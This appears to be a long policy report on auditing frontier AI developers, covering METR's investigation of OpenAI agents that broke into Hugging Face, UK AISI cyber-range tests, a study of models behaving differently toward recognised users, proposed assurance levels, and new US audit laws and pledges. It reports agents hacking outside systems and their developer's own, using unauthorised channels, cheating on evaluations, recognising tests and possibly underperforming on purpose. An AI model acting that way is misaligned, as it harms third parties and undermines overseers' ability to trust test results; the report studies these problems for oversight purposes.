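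The investigators could not read all of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and their analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, which was also hard to check. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Greenblatt estimated that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Using an audited model as an auditor would score poorly on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence because the auditor and the audited system share components.

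The agreed questions also left out much of what the public might want to know. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents got into its systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's 37-page account and METR's 91-page one appeared on the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's version and could not vouch for it.

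METR stated that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that the investigators knew a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for tightly restricting the investigators. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested legally requiring companies to grant it after serious incidents. METR has itself urged companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's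 investigation.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI tries to find out what a model could do before anyone misuses it, whereas METR was reconstructing something that had already happened. AISI does this partly by testing the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks.

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

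*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it.

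| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A dozen runs are enough to show a large change. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network. Three successes in ten on the easier network give an interval of about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview. But each interval accounts only for chance variation between runs on one network, and repeating the test there cannot show how the model would do on another.

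The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A typical attack lasted many hours, during which security staff could have noticed it. The test is therefore a poor guide to what a customer could do with the public product. It is more useful for estimating what might happen if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model.

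AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking ability. An outside test makes that rating more believable, but OpenAI itself set the threshold for "Critical".

### Models that recognise their user

Testers often give a model an invented user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study from August 2026, investigated whether models treat such a user like a person they recognise. The researchers drew up 280 identities in four groups of 70:

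- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the first group
- celebrities from other fields
- invented members of the general US population.

The second group let the researchers separate the effect of a famous name from that of an employer. They put each identity into the background information that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives to a model. They then gave two Claude models four kinds of task that did not depend on who was asking, with about 100 examples of each. The models had to predict their own behaviour in an ethical dilemma, estimate their chance of solving a hard question, grade an answer, and respond to a request that might be harmful.

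When the user was a well-known AI figure, the model's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower than with an ordinary user. Its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It refused requests about as often. Invented people with the same employers as the well-known figures had a smaller effect in the same direction.

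The effects were larger than these averages for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the first measure fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. She and Greenblatt, one of the investigators at OpenAI, showed the largest overall effects. Greenblatt studied existing transcripts there, so his name could not have changed what the attacking agents did. But a live test run from his account might give different results from the same test run by a stranger.

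The researchers also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 after correction for the number of models. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning (one did so in 64% of cases), while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Auditors who read only the reasoning would usually miss the effect.

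The size of these effects may not be typical. Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped others that had not, including one in which the model judged whether a transcript showed cheating. They also picked Claude models with some of the largest effects. Most of the tasks measured what models said about themselves or others, not how well they did important work. An auditor can guard against the problem with little extra work by running part of a test under several identities, much like a paired test of a hiring tool.

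### Auditing the company as well as the model

METR, AISI and Transluce each answered a question about how models behave. An accurate answer can still give the wrong impression of the company that built them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes four ways in which this can happen:

- The auditor tests the best-known product while the company uses a riskier model internally.
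- The company changes a filter, gives the model a new tool or alters its instructions after the audit, so the result no longer applies.
- Each part seems safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry it out as a series of small steps when it works as an agent.
- The public product is secure, but the model's files are not. A thief could run a stolen model without any of the product's safeguards.

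The Hugging Face attack, six months after the paper appeared, illustrates the first problem. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance together. They include hardware because unexplained use of chips could reveal an undisclosed training run. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff follow the written rules. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

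### The four assurance levels

No auditor can check everything at once, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how far readers can rely on a finding, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access | Effort | A conclusion it could support | What could still go undetected |
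|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with safeguards on and off, plus some internal information | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests over three weeks found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, training and test logs, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Several months; $1 million or more | The company's own test results are repeatable, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
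| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has had no hidden training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from hardware and software, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

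The main change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that auditors no longer rely mostly on the company's word. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an arms-control agreement, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

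They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain, and METR's investigation suggests that some may be too low. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of free model access in six days, which, even without salaries, is within the range given for a whole AAL-1 audit. An incident with more than a thousand long transcripts is unusual, but audits of large groups of agents will probably produce similar amounts of material.

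### Where current practice falls

In December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, tested a model once, and did not retest it when it changed. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

The 2026 work fits this scale unevenly. Transluce's study used access available to any paying customer, so it falls below AAL-1 as an audit of a developer, though it was not meant as one. AISI could test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which fits the technical half of AAL-1, but the network test did not cover how OpenAI makes decisions. METR's investigators at OpenAI saw agents' raw reasoning and interviewed staff, as auditors might at AAL-2, but they had only six days, and OpenAI's governance was outside their remit.

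METR's October assessment of Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because the work took months and the team had access similar to an employee's. But it focused on how much AI was speeding up research, while an AAL-2 audit would look at the company's practices more broadly. None of this work approaches AAL-3, which requires access to everything and payment from an outside source for several years.

### Too few experts and too little time

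Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and developers can usually pay them more than auditors can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for each part of the job, such as computer security or biology, and that a new accreditation scheme could help the profession grow without lowering its standards. Subcontracting uses the available experts more efficiently but does not train new ones. Some of the group also work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, which could all gain from more demand for audits. This conflict of interest does not make their argument wrong.

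AI agents can do some of the work, and METR could not have analysed so many transcripts without them. In METR's experience, however, the agents' mistakes also create more checking for the few experts available. AISI has released free software that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against its transcript. Another AISI tool saves computing time by ending a test once the result is precise enough.

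Testing windows are short because companies want to release a model soon after finishing it. AISI had four days, 10 to 13 November, to test GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published its results on 1 December, as Constantin reports. If the tests had revealed a serious unexpected problem, OpenAI would have had little time to respond. Customers could also use the model before they could read the test results.

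Auditors can start earlier, as embedded evaluators would, or assess risks beyond those of the current model. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR also considered whether modest further development could create certain risks, which helps its findings remain applicable after the next update. Brundage and colleagues propose checking fast-changing parts of a system continuously and starting a new review after a major release or incident. Slower-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, would need only periodic review.

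### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted by Constantin). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. At the faster rate, the length roughly doubles in the five months it took to build Zero Energy, and newer models have exceeded that trend.

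A test that every model passes can still be useful if it also measures how efficiently they pass. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one took less than half the time and cost less than half as much. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends using networks with active defenders, which would also correct one of the main weaknesses of AISI's test. Active defenders make tests more expensive to build, and harder to repeat exactly because they do not react the same way each time.

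Models that recognise a test and change their behaviour are harder to deal with, and Anthropic also acknowledges this risk. In one experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. AISI also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. Test results can overstate a model's capability if it cheats, or its safety if it deliberately does badly.

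More realistic tests make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, but they cannot rule this out. At AAL-2, auditors would use access to a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, so they would not have to rely on the model admitting it. Auditors can also study what agents did in real incidents, as METR did, though some of the harm has already happened by then.

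Realistic tests can be dangerous, because an agent that can attack a convincing imitation of a company may be able to attack a real one. In 2026, during a routine test of hacking skill, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an account of the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had behaved that way, and tightened the security of its test systems. In October it acknowledged that some of this security work was unfinished.

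## Laws and pledges that require audits of frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. In 2026 Illinois became the only US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California passed two laws about auditors. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire an auditor. Virginia is not in the table because it has so far ordered only a study.

| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
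|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody, under these two laws | Nobody, but six companies have promised to hire an auditor |
| Against what? | The Act's rules on safety frameworks, risk reports and public statements | State law, if a company has an audit | The company's own safety controls |
| By whom? | An outside body with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer | A registered auditor, which the state may also recognise as an expert | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no definition of either |
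| With what access? | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps in the evidence | No terms in the dated commitments |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | Details about the auditor, but not the audit report | Nothing in the dated commitments |
| From when? | 1 January 2028 | Criteria for expert auditors by January 2028 and a register by January 2029 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
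| With what penalty? | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Removal of the auditor from the register | None |

### The audit that Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reports that he believes Congress and the president should pass similar laws but have "so far been unwilling". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of earlier laws in California and New York. Neither of those laws requires a yearly audit.

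The Act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, places this duty on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later training counts towards the total, so a company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it would cross the computing threshold. A start-up with an equally large model but revenue of $400 million would have to publish basic information about the model but would not need an audit.

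The auditor checks whether the company has followed Section 10 of the Act. Much of that section is about the "frontier AI framework", a published document explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model's files. It must also cover models used inside the company, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The section also requires the company to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and to send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

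The Act does not set a maximum level of risk. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability and delay any model that can break into a well-defended network, the auditor should report a model released before those tests finish. But if the company sets the danger threshold so high that no model reaches it, the company can pass the audit by following a useless rule. Anyone can read the framework, and the company must publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change, so people could at least criticize a weak rule.

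The developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The payment must not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two companies are jointly investing in testing Anthropic's models. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, but no public body has to confirm this before the audit begins.

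The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to test a model or interview staff, but it does require a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them. That assessment would be hard to do from documents alone.

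Under the Illinois law, the auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also explain its methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Readers could learn more from these details than from an overall opinion under the EU's Digital Services Act. But the Illinois law does not define "substantially", and the company does not have to adopt the recommendations or, unlike platforms in the EU, reply to them.

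Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The state's Attorney General also receives a redacted copy. Any unredacted reports that officials hold are exempt from public-records requests, but the Act does not require the company to provide one. Officials may therefore be no more able than the public to judge whether a redaction was justified.

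Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Act takes effect in January 2027 but that some duties, including the audit, start in January 2028. The duty to have a framework starts then too, so the first auditors may have only a few months of practice under the framework to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

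Only the Attorney General can sue a company for skipping an audit, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second level of assurance would cost $1 million or more, so the penalty for a first violation could be less than the price of a thorough audit. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 6% would be $30 million. Openly defying the law would also lose a company some goodwill.

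A company that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the Act, so a critical audit report could give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit, although the report does not itself lead to a penalty. The audit therefore has more serious consequences than a bias audit in New York City, where an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The risk of a lawsuit also gives the company a reason to write a vague framework and choose a lenient auditor.

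### California regulates the auditors

Illinois made audits compulsory but did not create a way to approve auditors. California created one without requiring audits, through SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply, what they must show and when they should lose that recognition. It must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from those companies if the amount does not depend on the result.

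The agency must set up working groups to help it identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil-society organisations only "as appropriate". Company engineers know the systems well, but their employers have an interest in standards that are easy to meet, and may agree on this even though they compete.

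No company has to hire an IVO. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence, but the court decides how much weight to give it.

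The presumption would probably have increased demand for audits. It would also have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne much of the loss from a certifier's mistake. Dropping it reduced these risks but left companies with less reason to volunteer for audits.

AB 1405 will create a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The rule applies to AI in general, so it could affect auditors of hiring software as well as auditors of frontier developers.

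The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system or model on behalf of a third party. The ban is therefore narrower than Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* suggests when it describes the ban as covering any AI audit. A newspaper that sends matched applications to a hiring tool seems to fall outside the ban because it works for itself and looks at outputs. The ban might cover a nonprofit hired by a campaign group to check whether a company's internal procedures satisfied California law.

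To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of its methods. The state does not examine its competence first, and the register must state that a listing is not an endorsement. Registered auditors then have continuing duties:

- They may not audit their own work or have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
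- They may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months.
- People working on the audit may not seek a job with the company until they have finished.
- They must keep the evidence behind their findings for at least 10 years.
- They may not stop their own employees from reporting misconduct to the state.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job at a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law prohibits job negotiations only until the audit ends, so the hope of a job could still influence a report.

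The law treats accountants who follow their profession's own standards as having met its rules on independence and the contents of reports. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids regulating accountants twice, but it may give large accounting firms an advantage over specialists who don't belong to a similar profession.

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report goes to the audited company and must state the audit's scope, its results, possible remedies for each fault and what evidence the auditor could not get. Knowing what evidence was missing would help readers recognise a narrow audit, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report. Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, but they will find it hard to recognise without the audit report.

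Ramos, a California reporter, writes that the governor's office called the two laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. The laws contain rules of conduct for auditors, but the agency still has to identify the technical standards. New York City adopted detailed rules for auditing hiring tools in 2023.

A developer could choose a California IVO for its Illinois audit, which would give some assurance that the auditor was competent. Illinois does not require this, and California may not have designated any IVOs when the Illinois audits begin.

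Virginia is considering a stricter system, in which the state would license IVOs. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how licensing should work, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that presented evidence on all three states' measures or offered input on their wording. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. Licensing normally requires the state to approve auditors before they start work, so Virginia could exclude incompetent firms that a register would list. It could also exclude competent firms if the commission recommended qualifications that only established firms hold.

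### The White House accord

President Donald Trump's administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

Under the accord, the companies monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings and the response to them. The accord set no dates for these steps.

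On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
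| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting at which independent board members check compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could usefully spend that month pointing out gaps in a draft, but if it later judged the finished standards, it would partly be judging its own work.

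Four weeks is long enough to sign a contract but not to do much auditing. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks on one question at Anthropic. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings to report a year later.

The news outlet Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the main pressure on the companies is political. The White House published the deadlines, so journalists can easily check in January which companies have hired an auditor. It will be harder to check whether the auditors had enough access or were free to criticise the companies.

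### Who would count as an auditor

It is unclear whether any of the six companies had chosen an auditor for the accord by early December. Anthropic already works with METR and Accenture, but these arrangements began separately from it. Whether either would satisfy the promise depends on what "external auditor" means.

Desai, Schellman's chief executive, wrote in November that the accord does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise either by giving a specialist team six months with its models and staff or by paying a consultancy to read its policies for a week, and in both cases it could truthfully say it had hired an external auditor.

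Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent checks on audit quality. She also argues that a good audit needs both people who understand how models behave and people experienced in testing a company's internal controls. METR is stronger on models, while accounting firms have more experience with controls.

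Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Her description of the gap is still convincing, because the later deadlines did not fill it, but her interest matters more when choosing a remedy. Accreditation can show that a firm follows a careful process, but no scheme has yet established that its members can judge whether a frontier model is safe. Strictly requiring accreditation could exclude some of the few people with relevant experience.

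The Illinois law may make it riskier to exaggerate the result of a voluntary audit. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company described a week-long review of its policies as proof that its models were safe, the Attorney General might have a case. A vague announcement that an audit had taken place would be much harder to challenge.

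### Ideas for a national system

The Center for Democracy and Technology's (CDT) *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of proposals from federal and state legislators, the executive branch and industry. In a companion article, CDT distinguishes several approaches. Some would require audits of particular uses of AI, as New York City does for hiring. Others would create a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs), put outside evaluators inside AI companies, set up a single testing body, or have a government agency approve systems before release.

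These approaches differ most in who chooses the assessor. In a market of IVOs, the developer usually chooses, so auditors may compete to be lenient. A single testing body would remove that choice. One possible model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Brokers fund it through fees but cannot choose their examiner. A similar body for AI could pool scarce experts and apply the same tests to every developer. However, its mistakes would also affect every developer, and because so few companies would pay its fees, each might have a lot of influence over it.

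A government agency with the power to approve models could stop a dangerous release. None of the measures adopted in 2026 gives auditors that power. The agency would need enough staff and time to reach sound decisions. AISI had only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and an agency with that little time would have to either approve models on weak evidence or delay their release.

Companies also have reason to worry about conflicting state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging, because Illinois, California and New York use similar definitions and thresholds. Only Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, so conflicting audit rules are still mostly a future problem. Compliance would become expensive if several states required separate audits against different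 criteria.

Illinois and California have both tried to limit duplication. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if it requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify because it does not require anything. When auditors apply to become or remain IVOs in California, the agency must let them reuse reports prepared for similar purposes where practicable.

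A uniform national system could still examine the wrong things. CDT says that New York City's law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. More auditors would not solve two other problems that CDT warns about: experts disagree about which AI risks matter most, and tests often fail to measure what their designers intended.

The Illinois law is narrow in a different way, because of how it defines catastrophic risk. The risk must be one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of teenagers to harm themselves, one at a time, would fall outside this definition,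 so its developer could pass the yearly audit without the auditor considering that harm.

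## Whether audits earn public trust

Parents who hear that a chatbot's developer has passed the Illinois audit may assume the chatbot is safe for children and trust it more than they have reason to. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill explains this kind of mistake by separating trust, an attitude people hold, from trustworthiness, which depends on how honest, competent and reliable someone is.

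O'Neill thinks people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who do not. Mistakes in either direction do harm. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents left their children at risk of measles because they distrusted the MMR vaccine. An audit is worth having if it helps people avoid such mistakes, so a rise in trust does not by itself show that an audit worked.

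Suppose vendors sell 100 hiring tools, 80 sound and 20 faulty. The table compares a strict audit of all 100 with a lenient one.

| | Strict audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tools that pass | 76 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Faulty tools that pass | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Share of passing tools that are sound | 95% | 83% |

In a market where 80% of AI tools are sound, passing a strict audit is good evidence that a tool is sound, but passing a lenient one is hardly any evidence. If buyers reacted to both certificates in the same way, a poll would show the same gain in trust for each, although only the strict audit justified it.

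### From a finding to a sensible judgement

An audit can help a job applicant decide whether to trust the warehouse company's tool only if the applicant has a reason to believe the auditor, can understand the finding, and sees some sign that the finding had an effect.

Few applicants can judge an auditor's statistics, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as who paid for the work and whether the auditor has been right before. This evidence can be hard to interpret. In the dispute over METR's ties to AI companies, well-informed people looked at the same friendships and funding and disagreed about whether METR was independent.

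An audit's findings may be unreadable to the public. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form, which patients often sign without understanding. The doctor may be trustworthy, but the form gives the patient no usable evidence of it. METR's 91-page account of the Hugging Face attack has much the same problem for a general reader. Simplifying findings, however, can hide important differences. O'Neill points out that school league tables treat exam passes in every subject as equal, though few people believe they are. The overall opinions in the EU's platform audits similarly hide how serious the failures were.

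When an audit has consequences, the audited organization has a reason to behave better, and outsiders can see that somebody took the audit seriously. The companies named in *Gender Shades* released new software within months. A New York employer can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the same tool, and an applicant who notices this may reasonably trust the employer less.

Audits can't do much to inform people's trust until they hear about the audit or the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that only 18% of people in the UK had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 83% of people across 47 countries were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. An audit law can still protect people who don't know about it.

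O'Neill noticed that trust had generally declined in polls over the same 20 or 30 years in which institutions became more accountable. Real misconduct explains some of the decline. She suspects another cause is reporting systems that may improve professionals' behavior without giving anyone else evidence they can use. The timing alone cannot prove this, but it is a good reason not to assume that more audits will increase trust.

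### Whom people want to test AI

Americans prefer outside testers for AI systems. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a nationally representative 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group. Asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The figures add up to more than 100% because many people chose more than one tester.

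The options a poll offers affect its results. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* describes a 2026 poll in which people supported the White House's plans for safety procedures by 20 to 1. Fewer than half of Gallup's respondents chose the government when they could also choose independent experts. The polls also differ in date and wording, but the 20-to-1 result does not show that people prefer government testers to other kinds.

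Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults. In the survey, 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 11% opposed it. The results don't include a separate figure for people who were unsure.

Another question in the same survey, which did let people decline to judge, asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic, the model's developer, more to determine whether a particular model was safe. Most people (56%) said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic. Many of those who support independent review in principle would therefore have no view on a real dispute.

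The Verasight question also did not specify who would choose or pay the evaluators. Someone who supports "independent" review might be unhappy to learn that developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors. In the same survey, 43% thought that the AI industry's proposed regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

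British opinion is similar. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) describes a poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where she works. In late 2025, 89% thought it important that AI is regulated independently, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. But 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

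In the institute's larger survey, of 3,513 UK residents in autumn 2024, respondents could choose several things that would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulation came first, at 72%, up from 62% two years earlier, although the two samples are not fully comparable. A way to appeal against AI decisions came second, at 65%. When asked who should be most responsible for safe use, 58% chose an independent regulator and the same share chose the companies developing AI. Many people seem to want outside oversight while still holding developers responsible.

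Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked most directly about audits, in a survey of more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated eight statements beginning "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…", each naming a different safeguard. The statement ending "it is assured by an independent third party" had the lowest agreement, at 74%. Agreement with the other seven ranged from 82% to 86%, and was highest for the right to opt out of having one's data used.

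People may doubt auditors, not know what "assured" means, or prefer safeguards they can use themselves. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. KPMG sells AI assurance, so there is little reason to suspect it of making outside checks look unpopular.

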